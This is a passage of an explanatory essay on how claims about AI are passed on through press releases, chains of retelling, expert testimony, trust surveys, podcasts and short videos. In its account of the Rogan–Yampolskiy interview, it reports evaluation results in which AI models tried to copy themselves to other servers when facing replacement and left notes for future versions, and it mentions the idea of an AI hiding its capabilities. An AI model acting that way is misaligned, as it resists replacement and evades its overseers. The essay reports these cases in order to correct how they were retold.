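| Animals to humans | 36 | 86 | 10 |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases, which scientists approve, before journalists covered the story. If the news stories on cause and effect were spread evenly over the releases, about 27% of them would be exaggerated and follow an exaggerated release (0.33 × 0.81), and 12% would be exaggerated even though the release was not (0.67 × 0.18). The press office would then be the likely origin of about seven in ten exaggerated stories. This is still a correlation, and an exciting result may lead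 the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate independently. The study also took the research paper as its baseline, although papers can overstate their own findings.

Exaggerated press releases got little or no extra coverage. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found the same for releases from scientific journals, and also found that releases with caveats did not get less coverage. When a release contained a caveat, the odds that the news story had one were nearly ten times higher. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) again found a link between exaggeration in releases and in news, using British research from 2014 and 2015. Press offices may have responded to the first study. *Causal overstatements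 reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer overstated causal claims after it, though other changes in those years could explain the drop.

In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested whether a caveat in a press release causes one in the news. They randomly assigned 312 releases from nine press offices to four groups. One group had its headline and main claim matched to the strength of the evidence, another gained an explicit statement about whether the study could show causation, a third got both changes and the fourth got neither. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories.

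Comparing the groups as assigned showed small effects. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the press release was meant to match it and 52% otherwise, and 15% of stories carried a caveat when the release was meant to include one, against 10% otherwise. But press officers did not always make the changes, and some releases in the comparison group were already cautious. Sorting the releases by what they actually contained gave much larger differences: 60% against 32% for headlines and 20% against 0% for caveats. Press officers who accept cautious wording may differ from those who don't, so these larger figures probably overstate the effect of the wording. Neither analysis found that caution reduced coverage. In a separate experiment, Bott and colleagues (2019) showed people news stories with and without caveats, and the caveats made readers more cautious without making the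 stories less interesting.

A press office can keep its own exaggeration out of the news fairly easily, but even on the generous reading, four out of five stories left out the caveat. It is uncertain whether this holds for AI. A university release usually has a peer-reviewed paper behind it, whereas an AI company has a product to sell and often announces results without such a paper, so a reporter has less to check the announcement against.

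The closest evidence on AI compares channels and does not follow individual claims. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 items about health uses of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from news, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The tone was positive overall and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024. When people mentioned risks, they mostly meant wrong information, and they rarely explained that these systems generate text instead of looking up an answer. TikTok and Reddit users were less likely than professional outlets to mention risks. The comparison doesn't show whether those users had read a warning and left it out or had never seen one.

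### Passing a message down a line

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier gave the first person in each chain of ten information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. Each person then told the next. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains produced quite different stories. People's sense of how risky triclosan was was transmitted better than the facts were, because each speaker changed the message to fit what they already thought, which then influenced the next listener. In the researchers' computer simulations, small biases grew more extreme along the chain, even when the starting message contradicted them.

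The experiment was not about AI, and strangers in a laboratory have less reason to check a claim than a board deciding on a purchase. If the result does carry over, the same news story could leave one group of friends more alarmed about AI and another more enthusiastic.

A short chain of retellings can be enough to lose a qualification. If each retelling independently keeps each qualification with probability p, the chance that a given one survives n retellings is pⁿ. With p = 0.8, that chance is 0.51 after three retellings and 0.41 after four. A claim with three qualifications would keep all of them through four retellings only about 7% of the time (0.41³). With p = 0.2, the rate from the press-release trial, the first retelling alone would lose most qualifications.

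The model leaves out listeners who check the original. Let q be the probability that a person who heard the claim without its qualification looks it up and puts it back. If sₙ is the chance that the qualification is present after n retellings, then

sₙ₊₁ = p·sₙ + q·(1 − sₙ)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the chance after four retellings is 0.49, compared with 0.41 in the simple model. With more retellings, it settles at q / (1 − p + q), which is one third, instead of falling towards zero. So a small minority of checkers makes more difference as the chain gets longer.

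Real retelling also branches, so a podcaster with a million listeners at the second step has far more influence on the outcome than the calculation implies. Speakers also tend to keep all three qualifications or drop them all, depending on how careful they are. The model doesn't distinguish a qualification that is still true from one that is out of date. Under the model, "nobody has verified the proof" surviving until 24 November would count as a success.

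Reassurance can spread faster than alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could send each other signals that a possible "disaster" was coming or that all was safe. Safe signals spread faster whether or not they were true, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* had people play several rounds. When a disaster was due, false reassurance again spread further in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. Participants could not reword the signals they passed on, and they found out whether the disaster had happened, which is feedback people seldom get about AI.

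### The social amplification of risk

Roger Kasperson and colleagues described this sort of process in 1988, well before these experiments. Their social amplification of risk framework aims to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause enormous public concern. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody outright, yet it damaged the whole American nuclear industry. The framework also covers attenuation, in which people pay little attention to a hazard that experts consider serious.

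*Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* summarises how the social amplification of risk works. After an event or a report of harm, people select some of its features, interpret them using what they already understand and pass on the result. Kasperson and colleagues called any person, group or organisation that does this an "amplification station". The public's response can then lead to lawsuits, higher insurance costs and loss of trust in institutions, and these effects can far exceed the original harm. A podcaster who covers an AI accident is a station in this sense, and so is a county board that cancels a contract because of the episode.

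Steve Rayner, replying in the same journal in 1988, objected to the framework's amplifier metaphor because an amplifier needs a clean original signal, and the framework seemed to give that role to the experts' estimate of the risk. Arie Rip argued in the same issue that talk of amplification invites officials to treat public concern as a fault to correct. In a later study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Judith Petts, Tom Horlick-Jones and Graham Murdock (2001) found that audiences compared and questioned what they heard rather than receiving it passively. Another problem is that the framework can fit any outcome, because it explains a rise in concern as amplification and a fall as attenuation.

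Rayner's objection is especially hard to answer for AI. A proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives a clear signal because it either passes the checks or fails them. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe can't be checked this way, and experts disagree about them. Researchers can measure whether a retelling matches its source, but not whether the public is more worried than it should be.

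Parts of the framework are easier to test. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* reports an experiment with about 490 people on using generative AI for health advice. Media messages that played up risk produced considerably higher perceived risk than messages that played up benefits. Message type accounted for about 20% of the variation in perceived risk after setting aside the other factors, and presenting the system as a professional medical model rather than a general-purpose one accounted for about 5%. Because the experiment compared two slanted messages, it doesn't show how much either would change perceived risk relative to a neutral account.

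### "Too dangerous to release"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and instead gave access to a group of technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Popular retellings shortened this to the claim that Anthropic had built an AI too dangerous to release.

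That phrase is close to the truth but leaves out a lot. Anthropic did release the model, to organisations it chose. Its stated worry was computer security, but a listener who hears only "too dangerous" can imagine any threat, and Pew's respondents already had *The Terminator* in mind. The phrase also makes a decision about one model at one time sound permanent. According to the company's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, in November it put a newer model on general sale as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and offered the same underlying model to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2. People who still cite Mythos as the AI that nobody may use are therefore repeating an outdated limit.

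Sceptics also shortened the story, calling the whole thing a publicity stunt. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. But this retelling leaves out the part of the claim that can be checked. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, the people who maintain the software can tell whether a security flaw exists.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and withheld the full version, citing concerns about malicious use. The *Guardian* reported that, according to its creators, it "may be too dangerous to release". Other people repeated the claim without the "may" or the attribution. OpenAI published the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 became a standard example of AI companies raising false alarms. That account also leaves out that OpenAI had described its original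 decision as an experiment.

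## Why people believe intermediaries about AI

Someone who hears that a company has built an AI too dangerous to release cannot test the model, and probably couldn't interpret the results if they could. They can only judge whether the person telling them is likely to be well informed and honest. People face the same problem with mechanics and doctors, so philosophers were working on it long before chatbots existed.

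### Choosing between experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that laypeople rely on experts blindly because they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman (2001) replied in *Experts* that a listener without those reasons can still have grounds for thinking that the expert has good ones. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use when two experts disagree: the arguments each one makes, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records. His examples come from fields such as medicine and astronomy, so the list still needs to be tested on AI.

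Suppose a podcast host with no technical training interviews an AI researcher. The researcher says that a new system can do a junior accountant's work without supervision, and that most accountants will lose their jobs within five years.

A non-technical host can't check the technical steps in a researcher's argument. Goldman thinks a novice can learn something by watching two experts argue, because an expert who rebuts every point and whose own points go unrebutted probably knows more. An interview with one guest doesn't provide this evidence, because no other expert is there to reply. The host can notice how quickly and smoothly the guest answers, but Goldman considers this a poor guide to expertise, since well-coached witnesses also answer smoothly. It may be an even worse guide on podcasts, where guests who talk well are more likely to be invited back.

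Credentials are easier to look up. A doctorate and published papers show that other experts once judged the researcher competent, but not that the researcher has used this particular system or understands accountancy.

The host can also ask who pays the guest. Goldman cites research by Mark Friedberg and colleagues on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The question is worth asking about AI because academics with industry ties got nearly two-thirds of the press mentions in the British and American comparison described earlier. Goldman worried more about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers competing for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, and a second guest from the same field would then not correct the first.

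Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a claim only experts can assess today may be one anybody can check later. In 2001, few people could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. AI suits this test unusually well because many predictions about it can be checked within a year or two. Vague predictions are weak evidence of expertise, though. Predicting that AI will keep improving has been safe for years, whereas a correct forecast of which tasks it would master, and when, is hard to get by luck. The test also can't help with some of the most important risk claims, such as the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because people have to decide whom to believe before the outcome is known.

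*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues, more pessimistically, that novices who try to settle such disputes won't reliably end up with better-justified judgments. If so, a listener who hears two AI experts disagree may do best to stay undecided. Goldman called his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom", and ended by asking what kinds of intermediary could help people trust experts for good reasons. One answer, suggested by the podcast, is a host who invites a rival, asks about money and plays back the guest's old predictions. This gives listeners evidence they would struggle to collect alone.

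### Experts outside their own field

The researcher's claim about jobs depends partly on AI, but also on what accountancy firms will pay for, what regulators allow and whether clients insist on dealing with a person. Ballantyne (2019), in *Mind*, used the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment on matters outside their field. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning describe one example, Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who championed the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. Ballantyne suspects that experts in front of a microphone find trespassing almost impossible to resist, and a long podcast interview gives them many opportunities to do it.

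Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when it belongs to several fields at once. *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty*, a forum post about his essay, gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which requires infrastructure engineering, climatology and other fields. Hardly anyone is an expert in all of them, so Ballantyne suggests drawing on several fields, for instance by collaborating. The effect of AI on jobs is also a hybridized question. An AI researcher trespasses on economics by forecasting unemployment, and an economist trespasses on computer science by assuming that AI systems won't change.

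Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, define a trespasser as someone without expertise who gives an opinion based on their own assessment of the evidence. By this definition, a pastor who reads a few charts and tells the congregation that the economists are wrong is trespassing, but a pastor who reports what most economists expect is not. They think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers do, provided that trespassers have relevant skills and evidence and a good sense of how and to whom they should defer.

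Noahpinion's blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* goes further, objecting that Ballantyne discusses excuses for trespassing without considering whether it might do systematic good, and that he doesn't address who assigns a question to one profession. The objection has some force for AI, because outsiders are well placed to notice if a whole field overrates its own evidence. An accountant listening to the podcast can't judge how the system works, but probably has expertise in accounting that the researcher lacks, and may realise that the researcher has left out half of what junior accountants do.

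### How far one report should move a belief

Agreement among experts, the remaining item on Goldman's list, is hard to use because its value depends on how the experts came to agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, asking a hundred of them reveals no more than asking the guru. Goldman proved this with Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change the probability of a claim. In its odds form, the rule is:

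new odds = old odds × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares how likely the source is to make the report if the claim is true with how likely it is to do so if the claim is false.

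Suppose a listener initially gives the claim about the accounting system a probability of 0.2. A source like the researcher would make such a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the probability rises to 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. The listener should take the claim more seriously but still think it is probably false.

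If five sources of this kind had each tested the system separately and all made the claim, the odds would rise to 0.25 × 2⁵ = 8, and the probability to 0.89. But if five shows had interviewed the same researcher, the probability should stay at 0.33. The second report multiplies the odds by its own ratio:

P(second report | first report, claim true) / P(second report | first report, claim false)

If a second show books the researcher because the first interview was popular, it would have done so whether or not the claim was true. The booking is equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the claim is true don't change. This holds even if the second show books only 40% of the first show's guests, as long as its choice has nothing to do with whether they were right.

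Source independence, the degree to which several reports rest on separate evidence rather than one shared origin, matters here. Independent sources may still agree often, because a true claim gives them all the same reason to report it. Each case in the table starts from a probability of 0.2, and all the inputs are invented.

| What the listener hears | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
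| One source | 2 | 0.33 |
| Five sources with separate evidence | 2⁵ = 32 | 0.89 |
| One guest on five shows | 2 × 1⁴ = 2 | 0.33 |
| One guest on five shows, with some checking by four of the hosts (ratio 1.5 each) | 2 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 10.1 | 0.72 |
| Five shows that may or may not share one source (even chance) | about 2.7 | 0.41 |
| A company praising its own product (90% likely if the praise is true, 80% if not) | 1.125 | 0.22 |

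Most listeners are in the position described in the fifth row, because they don't know where the five shows got the claim. The answer for them is much closer to 0.33 than to 0.89, because agreement among all five shows is itself a sign of copying. Five independent sources of this quality would all report a true claim only about a third of the time (0.8⁵), while five copies always agree.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people can reasonably treat experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because two people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same person. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so a poll of a hundred of them provides fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

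Bayes' rule also shows why a speaker's interests matter. A company's praise for its product barely changes the odds that the product is good, because the company would say much the same if it were mediocre. An admission can be much stronger evidence. If a company would admit a flaw 20% of the time when the flaw exists and 1% of the time when it doesn't, an admission multiplies the odds of the flaw by 20, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.83. It is hard to say how much "Our model is too dangerous to release" should change the odds, since it is partly an admission of risk and partly an advertisement for the model's abilities.

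Within days of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, news stories had repeated Alpöge's announcement and separately written checking programs had accepted the proof. Each program's acceptance was evidence that the proof was correct, because the program could have rejected it. The news stories added almost no evidence, however many there were, because they only passed on the announcement.

### Whom people say they trust

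These calculations describe how a careful listener ought to reason, while surveys measure whom people trust. The communications firm Edelman (2025) surveyed 5,000 people online in October 2025, 1,000 in each of five countries. It asked how much they trusted various groups to tell them the truth about generative AI, and counted an answer of 6 or more on a nine-point scale as trust.

| Percentage who trust each group to tell the truth about generative AI | US | UK | Germany | Brazil | China |
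|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone like me" | 68 | 68 | 62 | 78 | 87 |
| Friends and family | 71 | 71 | 60 | 69 | 88 |
| Scientists and other experts who study AI | 53 | 60 | 55 | 72 | 87 |
| Scientists and other experts at companies helping to develop AI | 43 | 47 | 47 | 65 | 87 |
| Their own CEO (employees only) | 50 | 52 | 46 | 67 | 83 |
| Journalists who cover technology | 40 | 40 | 41 | 55 | 84 |
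| CEOs in general | 27 | 32 | 33 | 54 | 83 |
| Influencers who focus on technology | 27 | 25 | 22 | 40 | 84 |
| Government leaders | 24 | 28 | 29 | 38 | not asked |

In Germany, the UK and the US, people trusted "someone like me" at least about twice as much as they trusted chief executives. The gap was smaller in Brazil and almost absent in China. People trusted government leaders even less, and less than half as much as "someone like me" in all four countries where Edelman asked about them. The Chinese answers are hard to interpret because every group, including influencers, scored between 80% and 88%. Respondents there may trust nearly everyone, or may be reluctant to give anyone a low mark.

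Edelman advises companies on how to communicate, so it has an interest in finding that the choice of messenger matters. Its report recommends that companies speak about AI through people's peers. The survey question looks neutral, though, so the percentages deserve more weight than this advice.

Americans trust their friends more than people who study AI, but the question was about telling the truth, so respondents may have been judging motives more than knowledge. That would also explain why scientists at AI companies scored 7 to 13 points lower than other AI scientists everywhere except China. It would fit the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which most Americans preferred researchers and international bodies for guidance on AI safety, since people can think a friend more honest and a researcher better informed.

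Trusting a friend causes problems when the friend is repeating someone else's claim. An American who would dismiss a chief executive's forecast about AI may accept it from a brother-in-law who heard it on a podcast. By Goldman's reasoning, the brother-in-law adds no evidence unless he checked the forecast, but the listener sees only the last person to repeat it. Podcasters may also gain trust through parasocial ties, the one-sided closeness that audiences feel with media personalities.

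Familiarity also seems to increase trust in employers. In the US, 50% of employees trusted their own chief executive to tell the truth about generative AI, while 27% of all adults trusted chief executives in general to do so. Only employees answered the first question, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 23-point gap. It is reasonable to expect a similar gap between trust in the influencers people follow and trust in influencers in general, but Edelman didn't ask about this. Trust in employers has limits. Given two options, 70% of Americans thought it more likely that business leaders would be less than honest with employees about AI job cuts, a subject on which leaders have a strong reason not to be candid.

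Young Americans report little trust in the executives of AI companies. A CNBC and Generation Lab survey published in August 2026 asked people aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI" (1,088 responses, according to Denver7). The question was about conduct, not about who is a good source of information. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 81% did not trust Alex Karp of Palantir, 71% did not trust Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. TechSpot reports that 26% trusted Sundar Pichai of Google and 24% trusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

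Across the two outlets, the shares of respondents who did and did not trust Altman add up to exactly 100%, and the same is true for Zuckerberg, so respondents probably couldn't answer "don't know". Many may never have heard of Amodei, and his 24% could reflect that as much as suspicion. Wilkins' headline also replaced "don't trust" with "hate", which the poll didn't measure.

### When critics make AI look useful

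A source's credibility can also have effects the speaker didn't intend. In May 2024, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025, *Expertise and emotion*) showed 102 Chinese university students 24 made-up posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. The researchers wrote the posts with ChatGPT, then translated and edited them. All were negative about AI, half of them strongly emotional and half milder. The posts appeared to come from 12 opinion leaders modelled on real accounts with more than 300,000 followers, six of whom looked like AI experts. After each post, the students rated how useful and how easy to use AI was on a seven-point scale.

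The students rated AI as more useful after reading criticism from apparent experts than from others, with averages of 4.77 and 4.58. The averages for ease of use were 3.91 and 3.83, and the direct comparison was not statistically significant. Students who read more emotional posts also rated AI as more useful, at 4.83 compared with 4.52. The emotional posts made students more anxious about AI, which lowered the ratings slightly, but not enough to cancel the increase.

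The experiment can't show that expert criticism makes people like AI more, because no group rated AI without first reading a critical post. Criticism from both kinds of author may have lowered opinions of AI, with the experts' posts lowering them a little less. Participants also rated AI's usefulness and ease of use, not its safety or whether they approved of it. Someone who reads an alarming post about AI taking jobs may conclude that AI must be very capable, and so become both more worried and more impressed.

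The experts and non-experts also had different posts, because each invented opinion leader was given two of their own. With only 12 posts on each side, a difference of 0.19 on a seven-point scale might come from the posts rather than the opinion leaders' expertise. Judging by the reported statistics, the main tests seem to have used only about 80 of the 102 students. The anxiety analysis treated about 2,400 ratings as if they came from different people, which makes its results look more certain than they are.

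Liu and colleagues suggest that distrust of experts caused the reversal, but they didn't measure distrust. They still advise science communicators to make full use of this "paradox effect" by having experts deliver negative information. An effect of a fifth of a point among students at Chinese universities is weak evidence for this advice. A better test would show the same posts under both kinds of name and include a group that read nothing about AI.

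## Podcasters and video creators

The Weibo experiment used made-up opinion leaders, and the students read only two posts from each. Someone who listens to one three-hour podcast a week, by contrast, spends more than 150 hours a year with its host. In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the word "para-social" for the tie that results, thinking of television presenters who chatted to the camera as if the viewer could answer. Podcasters and video creators can also stream live and reply to comments, so the relationship can feel mutual even though the creator has never heard of most followers.

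A parasocial relationship can help listeners judge a host. Someone who has listened for several years may know which subjects the host exaggerates and which of the host's predictions failed, which is more than most people know about a newspaper reporter. But claims about AI on these shows usually come from a guest or from an article the host has read, and listeners can easily extend their trust in the host to a guest the host has just met.

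### The audience and the format

Few Americans rely mainly on these shows for news. In *What Podcaster Audiences Want From U.S. Democracy*, a Gallup analysis by Miljanich and Lall, about 1,000 of the more than 20,000 adults surveyed in 2025 (roughly 5%) named a podcaster or influencer among their top news sources. These people differ from their parties in some ways. For example, 41% of followers of right-leaning hosts thought voting was a very effective way to influence government, compared with 51% of Republicans. The survey can't show whether the hosts made their followers more sceptical of voting or attracted people who already were.

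The 5% understates the reach of the biggest shows, because many people listen to them for fun and wouldn't call them news. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) used records of what a large panel of Americans watched and listened to online. The panel spent 28,522 hours with Joe Rogan, a comedian and sports commentator, more than with any other creator or outlet that the researchers counted as news or politics. Men accounted for 83% of those hours. The paper's tables show that men aged 19 to 28 make up only 15% of his audience. Its introduction gives the impression that young men make up nearly 90%, but that figure is the share of men among his listeners aged 19 to 28.

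Most of what these listeners hear is not about public affairs. Ash and colleagues split transcripts of Rogan's episodes from 2011 to 2025 into overlapping passages of 256 words and used a language model to label them. About 8.5% had a political slant, compared with between a third and two-thirds on nine cable news programmes. Across 22 online talk shows, including Rogan's, 43.1% of episodes mixed politics with entertainment, compared with 16.9% of cable episodes. Someone who would never choose a programme about AI policy may therefore hear an hour on the subject because they like the host.

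The host also does jobs that a newspaper divides among several people, such as choosing whom to interview, asking the questions and deciding what to cut. Often nobody with technical knowledge checks the episode before it goes out. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a Pew finding that 77% of prominent news influencers have never worked for a news organisation.

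Nobody seems to have counted claims about AI in podcasts the way researchers have in newspapers. Ash and colleagues collected transcripts that would be a good place to start, but they coded them for politics. For now, the best evidence on how podcasts treat AI comes from individual interviews, which may not be typical.

### Two guests on one show

In July 2025 Rogan interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who argues that people could never permanently control a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than they are. Speak's automatic transcript of the episode, *#2345*, is rough (the year 2045 appears as "02/1945"), but the first 18 minutes are clear enough to follow what happened to each claim.

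Rogan began by remarking that people with money in AI companies tended to tell him AI would be good for humanity, which is the kind of attention to interests that Goldman recommends. Yampolskiy replied, "All of them are on record as saying this is gonna kill us", and mentioned a 30% chance that humanity dies. Rogan didn't ask who had said so. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement didn't predict extinction. About twelve minutes later, Rogan brought up a counterexample, Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies who had dismissed such warnings as fearmongering.

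Yampolskiy then attributed the 30% figure to surveys of machine-learning experts. In the largest such survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The averages were higher, roughly 14% to 19%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Even a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad is alarming, so the accurate figure would have supported his argument nearly as well.

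Rogan's retellings were looser. He said that a version of ChatGPT, when its makers were talking about replacing it, had started uploading itself to different servers and leaving messages for its future self. He seems to have merged at least two sets of tests. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that some models tried to copy what they took to be their own files to another server after reading planted documents about their replacement. The server and files were fake, so no model actually copied itself. The notes to future selves came from later tests of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Yampolskiy didn't correct him, and replied only that people had predicted such things decades earlier.

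Rogan also mentioned a study showing a "decrease in cognitive function" in people who relied on ChatGPT. He may have meant the MIT study that was in the news at the time, which recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays and can't show a general decline. Yampolskiy compared the effect to losing one's sense of direction by relying on GPS, and the conversation moved on.

Elsewhere the guest was more cautious than the host. When Rogan wondered whether AI was already spreading confusion online for its own benefit, Yampolskiy said he didn't think it could plan like that yet. Rogan then said that if he were an AI he would hide his abilities, and Yampolskiy answered that people would not know, and that "some people think already it's happening". Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* presented Yampolskiy as the source of the claim that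 AI might already be hiding its real capabilities, although Rogan had raised the idea and Yampolskiy had attributed it to unnamed other people.

Neither man examined the main argument closely. Yampolskiy said that if a system makes one mistake in a billion, and makes a billion decisions a minute, then "in ten minutes, you are screwed". That rate gives about ten mistakes in ten minutes, but the conclusion also requires that a single mistake could be fatal and irreversible. Yampolskiy thinks it could be, because he expects a hostile superintelligence to allow no second chance. A sceptical computer scientist would still have asked why most of the mistakes wouldn't be harmless, as most software errors are.

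In December 2025 Rogan interviewed Jensen Huang, who was running Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. News outlets reported the interview very differently. The headline of Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Joe Rogan* (2025) was that nobody "really knows" AI's endgame. Ticong (2025), in *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*, reported that AI was getting safer and that Huang thought a takeover "extremely unlikely". The technology site TweakTown ran a headline in which he ruled out an AI doomsday altogether, and also reported his forecast that AI would generate 90% of the world's knowledge within a few years. Huang may have said all of these things in one long conversation, but someone who saw a single headline would think he was unsure, fairly confident or certain, depending on the outlet.

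Huang profits from spending on AI as directly as almost anybody, so his reassurance should barely change a listener's estimate of the risk. Yampolskiy has much less money at stake, though he does sell books about the danger. Rogan had both of them on his show, and his own opinions don't fit neatly into either camp. *Joe Rogan on AI safety*, a listener's forum post, describes an episode from a few weeks before the Yampolskiy interview in which Rogan was appalled by a plan in Congress to block AI regulation for ten years. The listener was surprised, because Andreessen had recently been on the show celebrating Trump's election and criticising the Biden administration's attempts to regulate AI.

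Hosts also share guests. Yampolskiy had already made his case on a show hosted by the computer scientist Lex Fridman, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. In September 2026 he told listeners of The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast about energy and the environment, that a pause in AI development would not be enough and that superintelligence needed a permanent ban. Huang also went on Fridman's show, where Fridman introduced Nvidia as one of the most important companies "in the history of human civilization", according to the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. A fan of long interviews could therefore hear much the same evidence several times within a couple of years.

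### What 25,000 short videos are about

Short videos are easier to study in bulk than three-hour conversations. For *Memes > Doom*, the newsletter Free Systems collected about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos about AI from 2026, with more than 2 billion views in total. It searched for keywords associated with positive or negative feelings about AI and transcribed the videos with speech-recognition software. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then filtered out irrelevant videos, labelled the rest as embracing or resisting AI, rechecked those labels under stricter rules and gave each video a topic. The researchers set the thresholds by comparing the models' answers with samples that people had checked. They also weighted each topic by views, so widely watched videos counted for more.

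Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one. The main topics were:

| Videos embracing AI | Share (%) | Videos resisting AI | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43 | Theft of creative work | 22 |
| Careers and productivity | 25 | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19 |
| Creative tools | 15 | Job losses | 13 |
| Education | 8 | General dislike of AI | 13 |
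| AI companions | 4 | Existential risk | 8 |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1 | Energy and data centres | 6 |

Creators mostly ignored the topics AI companies promote, such as scientific discoveries, and instead posted videos of dancing pandas and tips for job hunting. Those who criticised AI also focused on different issues from politicians and AI researchers. The largest and best-organised group of critics were artists and their supporters, who used hashtags such as #noAI and encouraged people to commission human work. In videos about job losses, creators often described how AI had replaced them, and many of the TikTok videos were about manual and service jobs instead of the office jobs that AI companies have warned about.

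The 8% for existential risk is close to the 7.2% that Allaham and colleagues found among news articles that reported harms from AI. The two studies sorted their material differently, so the match may be partly coincidence, but neither supports the idea that the public is overwhelmed with stories about extinction. Many popular videos on the subject showed clips of a few well-known experts, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, or summarized their views. Creators sometimes added other material. For example, one popular TikTok about Anthropic's Mythos model included footage of Ultron, a robot villain from the Marvel films.

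Free Systems calls this a "census", but it searched for words expressing approval or disapproval, which misses videos that use or describe AI without judging it. The ratio of approving to disapproving videos also depends on how many words of each kind were in the search, since a longer list of disapproving words would probably have found more disapproving videos.

A reader of the article pointed out that views aren't endorsement. People watch videos they hate, and platforms show videos to people who never asked for them, so the ratio may mostly reflect which videos earn creators money. Another reader questioned counting memes as favourable to AI, since a creator can use an image generator without having any opinion about it. Without the memes, the ratio falls from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, assuming that their 43% share of views also applies to the number of videos. The software would also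 have struggled with the memes, because a video of a dancing panda, for example, has little speech to transcribe.

The memes may still teach people something about AI. Someone who has watched fifty convincing fake animal videos has good first-hand evidence that AI can make them. People can't form views this way about whether AI can diagnose disease or cause human extinction.

### An experiment with new favourites

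Video counts don't measure whether the videos change anyone's mind. The strongest evidence on that comes from two studies of American politics, not AI.

Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, around the presidential election, they encouraged most of these people to start following five new creators. A computer program matched the creators to each person's tastes. Participants received recommendations from one of three pools of 20:

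- progressive commentators who mostly covered politics;
- progressive-minded creators who mostly covered food, fashion, comedy and the like, but who had been making around ten videos each on subjects such as health costs and climate change for a fellowship that paid them;
- creators who stayed away from politics, as a placebo.

Some participants got only the recommendations. Others also got a dollar for each creator they followed, and a third group could earn $20 every two weeks by passing a quiz on what their creators had posted. The quiz avoided politics so that the questions themselves wouldn't teach participants about it. Of two further groups, one received nothing and the other received texts and emails every two weeks that summarised the political messages without involving a creator.

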